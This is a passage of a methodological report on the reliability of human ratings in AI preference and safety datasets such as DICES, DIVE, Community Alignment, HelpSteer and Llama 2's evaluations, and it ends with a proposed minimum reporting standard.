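The same calculation works on rating scales if squared differences replace disagreements. For overall similarity, 22% of pairs of scores from different raters were at least two points apart, so the average squared difference was at least 0.88. When the same rater repeated a judgement, the average squared difference was 0.33. Inconsistency therefore accounts for at most 38% of the disagreement, and the rest comes from lasting differences between raters. For meaning, which had the lowest alpha, inconsistency accounts for at most 28%. Each estimate depends on only 24 repeats, and the raters may have remembered some of their earlier scores.

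PluriHarms offers indirect evidence of lasting differences too. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for 50 others. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the whole group's average scores instead. Random inconsistency can't improve predictions, so part of the disagreement about harm must be stable. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict a person is in general rather than what that person considers harmful.

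### The price of repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their full set of checks, which includes reworded items and interviews, would be expensive. For routine work, they suggest repeating about 5% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in another session. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, this adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual rater's consistency. A PRISM participant scored about 46 answers, so repeating 5% of them would give only about two repeats per person. But across 1,500 people that would be over 3,000 repeats, enough to estimate average consistency to within about two percentage points.

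## DICES and Community Alignment: agreement within and between groups of raters

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within one pool of raters, and another pool may agree just as well on different answers. If raters differ consistently by country, age or gender, a reliability figure depends on whom the developer recruited. Researchers can study this with DICES, a set of safety ratings from Google, and Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta. Both include raters' demographics, and unlike in PRISM, many people judged the same texts.

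### Two groups that agree perfectly within themselves

Suppose two equally large groups judge the same comparisons. Members of the same group always agree, but the two groups disagree on a third of the comparisons. Both answers are equally common overall, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.5.

| Pairs of raters drawn from | Disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| The same group | 0 | 1 |
| Different groups | 1/3 | 0.33 |
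| The mixed pool | 1/6 | 0.67 |

(Half of the pairs in a large mixed pool come from different groups, so its disagreement is half of a third.)

If two companies each recruited raters from a different group, both would report perfect reliability, but their reward models would rank responses in opposite order on a third of comparisons. If one company recruited from both groups, its reliability would barely reach Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, even though none of its raters was careless.

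Alpha also depends on the mix of raters. If the smaller group supplies 10% of the raters, only 18% of rater pairs are mixed and alpha is 0.88. Alpha stays above 0.80 until the smaller group's share reaches about 18%. Even at shares well below that, majority votes will go against the smaller group on nearly every contested comparison. A high alpha can therefore mean that the developer recruited few people who would have disagreed.

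### DICES: about a hundred raters for every conversation

DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses two samples drawn from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each sampled conversation.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
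| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Raters later excluded | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Each rater judged | Part of the sample | Every conversation |
| Safety labels from experts | No | Yes |

The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answers "yes" to any of them, that rater's overall verdict on the reply is "unsafe". In DICES-350, about 60% of the overall verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

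The DICES researchers excluded raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. In DICES-350 this removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, so the quality check also changed the pool's gender balance. The released data includes the excluded raters, so others can test how much the exclusions affect the results.

Alpha for the remaining 104 raters is about 0.17, estimated from published figures for men, women and mixed pairs. Two raters gave the same verdict about 57% of the time, compared with the 48% expected by chance with this mix of labels. The average rating of the whole pool is far more reliable than a single rater's verdict. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) split the DICES-350 raters into random halves and found a correlation of 0.95 between the halves' average ratings, close to the 0.92 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

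Google's own safety experts also labelled these conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. If the experts called about half of the conversations unsafe, roughly in line with the sampling plan, alpha between the two sets of labels is 0.27. A second crowd from the same source would reproduce the first crowd's averages almost exactly, and both would differ from the experts on about a third of conversations. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, a study of the same 350 conversations, argues against treating the expert labels as the truth, because the choice of who judges safety and who defines it can change the conclusion. The experts' own reliability is unknown, because one expert wrote each label and five others verified it instead of judging independently.

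### GRASP: agreement within a group, agreement across its boundary

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way to test whether a group of raters shares a perspective. They calculate three numbers for each group:

- In-group agreement is alpha among the group's own members.
- Cross-group agreement is a similar statistic in which every pair consists of one member and one outsider.
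- The group association index is the first number divided by the second. It is 1 if members agree with each other no more than with outsiders, and it would be 3 for the two groups in the example above.

Ordinary significance tests assume independent data, but here each rater contributes hundreds of ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters without changing the ratings, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times. If few shuffled groups produce a value as extreme as the real one, the result is significant. They also report which results remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false discoveries when many groups are tested.

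The p-value is too low because it counts only shuffles on the same side of the median as the observed value. As a result, 10% of tests will fall below 0.05 by chance. In DICES-350, 17 of about 60 results fell below 0.05, compared with about six expected by chance, so some of the group differences are probably real. Only the index for White men and the cross-group agreement of Latine women remained significant after the correction.

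The table shows the race-and-gender groups with significant results. The last column isn't from *GRASP* and is explained below.

| Group | Raters | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index | Estimated correlation with other raters' average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
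| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 1.17 |

Age and gender had no significant effect on their own. The index of 0.91 for White raters as a whole hides the contrast between White men and White women. White men stood out partly because they said "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

### Different opinions or different consistency?

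A group can have a high index without holding a different opinion. Suppose everyone has the same view of safety, but a third of one group's members click at random. A pair within that group is informative only if both members are paying attention, which happens 4/9 of the time. A pair with an outsider is informative whenever the group's own member is paying attention, which happens 2/3 of the time. The group's index is therefore 4/9 divided by 2/3, or 0.67. By the same logic, an unusually careful group will have an index above 1 even if it shares everyone else's view.

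The standard remedy for this in psychology is the correction for attenuation. If two groups share one view and differ only in consistency, their cross-group agreement should equal the square root of the product of their in-group agreements. Dividing the actual cross-group agreement by that square root gives the approximate correlation between the groups' average views, with the noise removed. This correlation is 1 when the views coincide and 0.33 in the two-group example.

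The last column of the table gives the results of this method for DICES-350, using an estimate of agreement among everyone outside each group. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so the values of 1.05 and 1.17 show how rough the method is with so few raters. Still, only the White men appear to have judged by a somewhat different standard. Latine and Black women held much the same view as everyone else and applied it more consistently, while Asian and White women applied it less consistently. The correlations for men and women overall are also about 1.

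The index can also fail to show a real difference between groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied *GRASP* to D3, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were. The average views of raters from North America and from the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) each have an estimated correlation of 0.87 to 0.89 with everyone else's. But the index was 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the Sinosphere, a value that suggests no group perspective. The Sinosphere's raters were less consistent with one another, which cancelled out their difference from everyone else in the index.

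The ranking of groups also depends on the statistic. Latine raters were the most cohesive racial group in DICES-350 by alpha, but White raters were the most cohesive by the average share of raters who chose their group's most popular verdict. The rankings differ because the second measure doesn't discount the agreement that comes from saying "safe" most of the time.

### Finer groups and small cells

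Later papers have built on DICES. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses it to show how to describe a dataset's raters in a machine-readable form. *SimBench* (2025) uses DICES-990, grouped by country, age, gender and education, to test how well language models simulate human answers.

The closest successor is DIVE, a dataset about the safety of AI-generated images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited equal numbers of people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. The 637 people who passed quality checks rated 1,000 images, shown with their prompts, for harm on a five-point scale. Overall reliability was 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

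DICES-350 shows why equal recruitment is useful. Google aimed for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and race, but Prabhakaran and colleagues count only two White millennials among the 104 raters, too few to estimate agreement within that group. They also count 42 raters from Generation X or older, while Aroyo and colleagues list only 31 before any exclusions, so results by age need particular care.

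DIVE only partly solves this. Each of the 30 groups supplied about one rating per image, so raters in the same group rarely rated the same image. Rastogi and colleagues write that groups defined by all three characteristics are more cohesive than broader ones, but their main results combine only two at a time. After correction for multiple tests, the index is significant for Black raters as a whole (1.12) and for those in the two younger age groups (1.30 and 1.39).

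They also simulated ordinary safety reviews by averaging the scores of five raters per image. For 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category, a panel of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters would probably report a problem where a panel of everyone else would not. That is only about 6% of the category, but a company that recruits from one population would consistently miss those images, even if its alpha were high.

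### Community Alignment: 3,603 raters in five countries

Raters in DICES and DIVE judge whether something is unsafe, while raters in Community Alignment choose the answer they prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report 233,319 comparisons that Meta collected in two rounds in 2025, two thirds of them in languages other than English. A vendor recruited 1,192 raters in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education.

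Raters chose the best of four answers at each turn of a conversation. Their instructions were to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, and the most active completed 249 conversations.

Meta's attention tests suit those instructions. In one, the user asks for a school science essay, and only one of the four answers is an essay. The others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Such a test catches raters who aren't reading, whereas a test of agreement with researchers can also remove raters for having unusual taste. Meta removed more than 350 raters who failed repeated checks of this and other kinds.

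In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same four answers for each of 2,582 prompts. MultiPref already had four raters per comparison, so Zhang and colleagues are wrong to call theirs the first preference dataset in which raters overlap, but having ten is a real advance. These shared comparisons make up at least 11% of the dataset, and all come from the first turn, because raters wrote their own prompts after that.

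The paper reports no alpha, kappa or percent agreement between raters for the dataset. It gives the accuracy of an AI judge against labels that the researchers assigned, but this doesn't measure agreement between raters. Anyone can calculate the missing figures from the individual choices Meta released, though the calculation must account for raters having four options. If all four are equally popular, chance disagreement is 0.75, so raters who agree half the time have an alpha of 0.33.

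The overlap is of limited use for comparing groups. Meta had the prompts translated but seems to have generated the answers separately in each language. If so, Brazilians and Italians never judged the same texts, and nobody can calculate agreement between them. Within the United States, 12% of raters were 55 or older, so ten randomly chosen raters would include two or more of them on only about a third of the prompts. Meta also excluded politics, misinformation, human rights and mental health from the shared prompts. Agreement on travel plans and professional emails is weak evidence of agreement on those subjects.

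### Giving raters something to disagree about

Raters' choices can reveal differences in their values only if the answers they choose from reflect different values. To test whether language models' answers do, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 per country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers selected answers that leaned towards opposite values, such as religion and family versus reason and individual choice. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts.

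In English, nearly all the models gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries but looked similar across them.

Some of the variation between people must be noise, because each person's score on a value dimension rests on about seven choices at most. If people chose at random, their scores would also cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the five countries would look alike. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is stable.

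The evidence about the models' answers is stronger. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

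They also tested whether this affects training. An AI judge picked the more traditional answer in each comparison, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on those choices. With independently written answers, the trained model was judged more traditional than the original 49% of the time, so it had not learned the preference. With the diversified answers, the figure was 81%. No human raters took part, but the experiment shows that a dataset can fail to convey a preference even when the rater is perfectly consistent.

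Meta used the same method to write answers for Community Alignment, which makes its agreement figures hard to compare with those of other datasets. More varied answers make choices easier for each person but also expose differences between people, so they could raise or lower alpha.

### What group categories leave out

The differences between groups in these studies are small compared with the differences within each group. In DIVE, the largest group difference was by ethnicity. A Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving an image a higher personal harm score than a White rater, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.55 when comparing women and men, and 0.503 when comparing the youngest and oldest groups.

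Movva and colleagues correlated each DICES-350 rater's ratings with GPT-4's. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across the whole pool and between 0.075 and 0.132 within race-and-gender groups, so raters in the same group often varied as much as the whole pool did. They found no significant differences between groups, but they stress that the sample was too small to rule them out.

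*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports a similar result for toxic comments. Giving a model each rater's demographic characteristics didn't significantly improve its predictions of that rater's labels. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a pattern in group averages holds for individuals. A developer would make this mistake if they read DIVE's results as "the Black view" of an image and gave every Black user a model tuned to it.

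*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) compared members of online communities with outsiders who judged the same posts about well-being. Kappa for agreement on the severity of distress ranged from 0.39 for a non-binary community to 0.49 for veterans. The overall tests for differences between communities weren't significant, so the researchers did not interpret the contrasts in their full sample.

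The categories are also broad. Google's survey offered "East or South-East Asian" and "Indian subcontinent" as separate answers, but DICES-350 reports both as Asian. Community Alignment divides French raters into immigrants and non-immigrants, and Indian raters into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other. Meta built a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country, but couldn't balance it by education. All raters had to know some English, and 77% of the American raters had finished a post-secondary degree. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating even the balanced subset as fully representative.

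Finer categories would help with some of this, but they make raters easier to identify. DICES links every rating to a person's gender, race and age group. Anyone who knew that a particular White millennial had taken part in DICES-350 could narrow that person's ratings down to two sets of 350 judgements on race, politics and medicine. Google's consent form allows the company to share de-identified data for any purpose. Raters can protect themselves by not answering demographic questions, and in Community Alignment 18% of the Americans declined to give their ethnicity. Researchers comparing groups then have to leave these raters out or guess which group they belong to.

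## What the datasets report and what they leave out

The table below shows what developers published about the reliability of each dataset described so far. It also includes the human evaluations in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's language model of that name. A dash means that the column doesn't apply or that the papers discussed here don't settle the point.

| Dataset | Raters per comparison | Overlap sample | Statistic | Before or after filtering | Margin of error | Codebook published | Rater composition | Individual labels with rater codes |
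|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Mostly 1 | 10–20% of each rater's work | Percent agreement, 72–73% | Probably after dropping indifferent judgements | Standard errors for most figures | Yes | Survey of 21 raters | Yes |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Mostly 1 | Not given | Percent agreement, 72.6% | Not stated | ±1.5 points | Excerpt | Survey of 19 raters out of about 40 | No |
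| HH-RLHF (2022) | 1 | About 320, raters against researchers | Percent agreement, 63% | Not stated | None | Excerpts | Survey of 143 raters | No |
| Llama 2 evaluations (2023) | 3 | All: about 4,000 helpfulness and 2,000 safety prompts | Gwet's AC2, 0.37–0.55 and 0.70–0.95 | No filter described | None | Rating scale for safety | Not given | No |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 3–5 | All | Weighted kappa, 0.791 and 0.878 | After (0.465 and 0.489 before) | None | Yes | US raters, no breakdown | Labels without codes |
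| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 3 or more | All | Weighted kappa, 0.890 | After only | None | Yes | Share of raters in each country | No codes |
| MultiPref (2024) | 4 | All | Weighted kappa, 0.268 | Before | None | – | Expert or online worker | Yes |
| PRISM (2024) | 1 | Almost none | None | – | – | None, by design | Detailed survey | Yes |
| DICES-350 (2023) | 123 | All | Alpha for each demographic group | After excluding 19 raters | Significance tests only | Safety questions | Gender, race, age | Yes |
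| Community Alignment (2026) | 10 or more on shared prompts, otherwise 1 | 2,582 prompts | None | – | – | Yes | Country, age, gender, ethnicity, education | Yes |

The figures in the fourth column can't be used to rank the datasets because they were calculated in different ways. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.890 and MultiPref one of 0.268, but NVIDIA calculated the first after removing the judgements that disagreed most. OpenAI's 73% and Anthropic's 63% are both percent agreement, but OpenAI compared screened raters with each other, while Anthropic compared raters with researchers. These choices can affect the figures more than the raters do, as the HelpSteer2-Preference results before and after filtering show.

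Few datasets report both rater agreement and detailed information about raters. PRISM and Community Alignment link every judgement to a survey of the person who made it, but don't report how much raters agree. OpenAI and NVIDIA report agreement for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3-Preference, but outsiders can't trace any judgement to a particular rater. DICES comes closest to providing all of this, but its raters judge whether a reply is safe rather than choose between two answers.

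Outsiders can calculate alpha for at least half of the rows in the table, because the developers released individual labels on overlapping items. The table has no column for test-retest consistency because none of the developers report deliberately repeating comparisons.

### Llama 2 and Gwet's coefficient

Meta had three people independently judge each comparison between Llama 2 and a rival model, using a seven-point scale for helpfulness. It measured their agreement with AC2, the version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered scales, which counts near misses as partial agreement. AC2 was lowest, at about 0.37, for closely matched models such as the largest Llama 2 and ChatGPT, where Llama 2 won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%. It was highest, at about 0.55, when one model was clearly better, so a developer could raise the figure by choosing a weaker rival.

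For safety, raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 mark safety violations, and scores of 3 to 5 mark safe answers that differ in helpfulness. AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches, with an average of 0.92 for Llama 2's own answers. The coefficient was higher for models with few violations, and *Llama 2* describes the whole range as a high degree of agreement.

However, AC2 can be high even when raters haven't looked at the answers. Suppose raters give scores of 5, 4 and 3 at random, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. AC2 is 0.82 with squared weights and 0.62 with linear weights. Alpha is 0 with either, because the scores are unrelated to the answers. AC2 subtracts less for chance agreement when raters mostly use a few of the available options, as they will when judging a mostly safe model. Meta's AC2 of 0.92 is therefore not evidence that its raters agreed about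 which answers were violations, though it doesn't show that they were guessing either.

With only two labels, a reader can convert AC1 into alpha if the developer also publishes how often raters used each label. Let p be the share of one label and c = 2p(1 − p). In a large sample,

alpha ≈ 1 − (1 − AC1)(1 − c) / c

An AC1 of 0.92 then corresponds to an alpha of 0.92 if both labels are equally common, 0.64 if 10% of labels are "unsafe", and 0.04 if 4% are. Meta's safety figure comes from a five-point scale, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly, but violations were about as rare as in the 4% case. By majority vote, raters judged 4.45% of answers from the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 to be violations.

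All of this concerns the evaluations. Meta also collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for training, and for these the paper reports only that agreement was higher when the two answers differed more. The accuracy of its reward models gives lower limits on agreement, by the same algebra as for Anthropic's data, but these limits are too low to tell us much. The best model predicted 63.2% of held-out helpfulness choices, which implies that raters would agree at least 53% of the time and that alpha is at least 0.07. For comparisons where raters called one answer "significantly better", accuracy was 80.7%, so alpha is at least 0.38.

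Meta also left out every safety comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, on the grounds that people will prefer safer answers. Some of those choices were probably mistakes, but others may have come from raters who thought the safe answer was useless. Meta doesn't report how many such choices there were.

### An audit of 2,667 labelling tasks

Incomplete reporting is common throughout research on language processing. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited papers published from 2018 to 2025 at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and kept 1,603 papers. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 26 kinds of information about each of the 2,667 tasks in which people had labelled, rated, compared or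 written text. To check the model, 12 researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

The last column of the table shows how well the model matched this hand coding.

| Detail | Reported in 2018–2021 | Reported in 2022–2025 | Reported overall | Alpha, model against hand coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How raters were recruited | 86.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% | 0.38 |
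| Number of items | 87.9% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 0.55 |
| An agreement statistic | 34.5% | 42.0% | 39.8% | 0.74 |
| Guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | 34.1% | 0.43 |
| Raters' language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | 24.0% | 0.64 |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | 18.7% | 0.69 |
| Raters' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 0.87 |

The rates for agreement statistics come from the paper's counts of tasks. The paper's own percentages differ somewhat because their denominator is the number of labels, and one task can have several statistics. A separate row implies that almost every paper reported an agreement *value*. That is impossible if most named no statistic, so the row probably contains a coding error.

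The 39.8% figure slightly understates reporting because it includes tasks with a single rater, where agreement can't be measured. It also includes 303 writing tasks, which the extraction rules automatically recorded as having no agreement statistic. Without the writing tasks, the rate is about 45%, still well below the 69% of content analyses that reported anything about reliability in the 1990s, which Lombard and colleagues considered poor.

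Krippendorff's alpha rose from the third most common agreement statistic in 2018–2021, behind Fleiss' and Cohen's kappa, to the most common in 2022–2025, when authors still used it for only 15% of tasks. Very few researchers kept disagreement as data. Of the 2,667 tasks, 336 ended in a majority vote and only 14 in a distribution of labels.

Reporting was weaker when people evaluated a model's output than when they created a dataset. Evaluation papers more often left out how raters were recruited, paid and trained, and how their work was checked. The gap lasted throughout the period, and it matters because an evaluation often supports a paper's main claim, such as that people prefer the new model to the old one.

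In 2022, the ACL introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, raters and ethics. To see whether it affected reporting, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the share of relevant details that authors reported for each task, then fitted a trend that could jump and change slope in 2022. Reporting had improved steadily before the checklist. The researchers found a modest rise in 2022, but no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and reporting then improved more slowly than before.

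They also ruled out the growing number of model evaluations as an explanation for the slowdown, because reporting levelled off for both evaluations and new datasets. Some authors may have changed their habits early, since NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar checklist in 2021. But this is a weak test, because the earlier trend covers only four years, the conferences adopted the checklist at different times, and there is no comparison group without a checklist. An average over many details can also hide large changes in a few. For example, the share of tasks with published guidelines roughly doubled.

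The audit's own reliability is modest. The human coders agreed 79.2% of the time, with an average alpha of 0.585. The model's average alpha against the final hand coding was 0.606. Kunilovskaya and colleagues call the human coders' agreement decent, but both alphas are below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Both are also slightly inflated because the researchers counted alpha as 1 for raters' political orientation. None of the hand-coded papers reported it, so alpha is undefined for that item. Without it, the averages are 0.57 and 0.59.

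Agreement between coders varied so much across items that the average is a poor guide to any particular result. The coders agreed well on whether a paper named an agreement statistic (alpha 0.82), so the finding that most tasks had no such statistic is fairly safe. They agreed poorly on whether the published guidelines were complete enough to repeat the work (alpha 0.33), so the 34.1% figure could be quite far off. The researchers warn that their rates may be too optimistic for the field as a whole because the search favoured papers that mention human raters in the title or abstract.

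### What the largest AI companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, found that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed very little about how they built their models. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and Anthropic and OpenAI each met at most three of the 34 on data, labour, computing and cost. Both are in a middle group of seven companies, which also includes Google and averaged 36 out of 100 overall.

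Three indicators concern data that people produced for the company:

- the five largest sources of such data;
- the instructions that the company gave these people;
- their pay, location and labour protections.

None of the 100 indicators covers how many people judged each item or how well they agreed, so a company could get a perfect score without publishing any evidence that its preference data are reliable. IBM's score of 95 was the highest in the index's history.

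OpenAI and Google submitted their own reports for the index. Anthropic didn't, so the researchers searched its website, papers and model cards (the documents companies publish alongside a new model). The scores are for Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which were the companies' flagship models in May 2025. All three have released newer models since.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this doesn't mean companies withdrew that much information. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. They also assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14.

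The index reports its reliability as simple percent agreement. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of 1,300 cases. Companies then supplied corrections that raised the average score by about 10 points, so roughly 31% of the initial scores were positive. At that rate, the researchers would disagree about 43% of the time by chance, which gives an alpha of about 0.75, respectable but slightly below 0.80.

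### Reliability figures in recent papers

Many papers from 2026 report a chance-corrected statistic as a matter of course, and some add a margin of error. But researchers still choose different statistics, often for tasks that look much alike:

| Paper | Task | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarify User Expertise* | Rating conversations from 1 to 5 | Gwet's AC2 | 0.52–0.87 |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | Rating interpretations from 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation, single ratings | 0.49–0.55 |
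| *PADMÉ* | Choosing the better of two conversations | Alpha, intended label against majority vote | 0.47 before filtering, 0.69 after |

These figures don't show whether the raters in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) were more reliable than those in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026). Gwet's AC2 would probably be higher than an intraclass correlation on the same ratings if most of them were 4s and 5s. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) uses Gwet's coefficients because kappa and alpha can fall sharply when one category dominates.

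Two figures within the same paper can also measure different things. *Clarify User Expertise* reports an average AC2 of 0.72 between people and 0.79 between people and an AI judge, and describes the two as comparable. The first figure measures agreement between individual ratings, while the second measures agreement between the AI judge and a score that combines several people's ratings. Combined scores contain less noise, so high agreement with them is easier to reach.

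*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) reports human agreement with its intended labels before and after filtering. The researchers generated pairs of conversations between a customer-service agent and a simulated customer, instructing the agent to do better in one of the two, for example by being friendlier. Six people, in two panels of three, judged 150 pairs. The majority chose the conversation intended to be better in 73.3% of pairs (95% interval: 66% to 80%). Two language models then checked the pairs, and the researchers dropped any pair where either model disagreed with the intended label. In the remaining 104 pairs, the human majority matched the label 84.6% of the time (76% to 90%).

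NVIDIA's filter removed judgements because they disagreed with other judgements, which automatically raised agreement. The models in *PADMÉ* never saw the human votes, so the rise from 73.3% to 84.6% is evidence that the filter removed bad labels. The human majority had matched the label in only 14 of the 36 pairs that the first model rejected. However, the sample is small, and Chang and colleagues don't give an interval for alpha. Applying the usual shortcut to their percentages gives an interval of 0.32 to 0.60 before filtering and 0.52 to 0.80 after. These alphas measure how well the intended labels match the majority, not how well the raters agreed with each other.

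As recently as 2025, *TaP* reported agreement as a simple percentage, 76.7% to 80.0% between pairs of raters. The raters could also declare a tie, so the usual shortcut for estimating alpha from percentage agreement isn't safe.

### Reading the statistics together

Retest consistency, agreement within groups and agreement between groups can together divide disagreement into three parts. Suppose raters belong to two equally large groups. Let S be the share of comparisons on which raters repeat their own earlier choice, W the share on which two raters from the same group agree, and B the share on which two raters from different groups agree. (S and W are averages over the two groups.) Then

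1 − B = (1 − S) + (S − W) + (W − B)

The equation is always true because S and W cancel out, but each term has a useful meaning. The first, 1 − S, measures inconsistency within a person. The second, S − W, measures lasting differences between members of the same group, by the same argument as for retests in general.

The third term, W − B, is the squared difference between the shares of the two groups that choose the first answer, averaged over all comparisons. If those shares are x and y in one comparison, two raters from different groups disagree with probability x(1 − y) + y(1 − x). Two raters from the same group disagree with probability x(1 − x) + y(1 − y), averaged over the two groups. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves (x − y)².

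In each of three hypothetical datasets, raters drawn from the whole pool agree 73% of the time and alpha is about 0.46.

| | S | W | B | Inconsistency | Differences within groups | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable judgements | 75% | 74% | 72% | 25 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| Stable individual differences | 95% | 74% | 72% | 5 points | 21 points | 2 points |
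| Group difference | 95% | 90% | 56% | 5 points | 5 points | 34 points |

As with retests alone, a personalised model could learn little from the first dataset and a lot from the second. Knowing a user's group would hardly help in either. In the third, knowing the group would be enough for most purposes, and a single model for everyone would often go against the preferences of one group or the other.

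Each pattern still has several possible explanations. A rater who reverses an earlier choice may have been careless, had no opinion, found the two answers equally good, or changed their mind. Repeating some very easy comparisons would help identify carelessness, because an attentive rater should almost never reverse those. But it wouldn't distinguish a rater with no opinion from one who thought hard and found the answers equally good.

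When raters are each consistent but disagree with one another, they may have different tastes or may have read the instructions differently. A developer could give half of the raters clearer instructions and see whether they agree more. But more agreement would not prove that the raters had read the original instructions differently, because some might have set their own tastes aside to follow the new ones, as Röttger and colleagues' raters seem to have done when they received detailed guidelines on hate speech.

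A gap between groups is just as ambiguous if the groups worked under different conditions. Raters in two countries may hold different values, or they may have worked for different vendors or read different translations. The calculation also depends on knowing the right groups. If nobody had recorded group membership in the third dataset, a researcher who split the raters at random would find W and B both at about 73% instead of 34 points apart, and the dataset would look almost the same as the second one.

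None of the three terms can reveal a bias that all raters share, such as a liking for long answers.

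## A minimum reporting standard for preference data

A developer could fill most of the gaps in these datasets with one page of figures, but no existing reporting standard requires all of those figures. The most complete rules on measuring agreement come from health research. AI researchers have written several guides to documenting datasets, but these cover raters' pay and backgrounds far better than agreement between raters.

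### What existing instruments cover

In 2011, Kottner, Audigé and colleagues proposed the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) for research in which, for example, several doctors read the same scans. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) has 15 items. Researchers have to give the number of raters, subjects and repeated measurements, explain how they drew the sample, and state whether raters worked independently. They also have to describe the raters' training and experience, and report a measure of uncertainty with their estimates.

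Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, found the guidelines very useful but recommended adding a description of the population the cases came from. The same addition would help with preference data, because agreement depends heavily on which prompts and answers raters see.

A group that includes several of the original authors is revising GRRAS. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers still confuse reliability with agreement and misapply the methods. The group's planned review of recent work excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new version may offer little help with AI judges.

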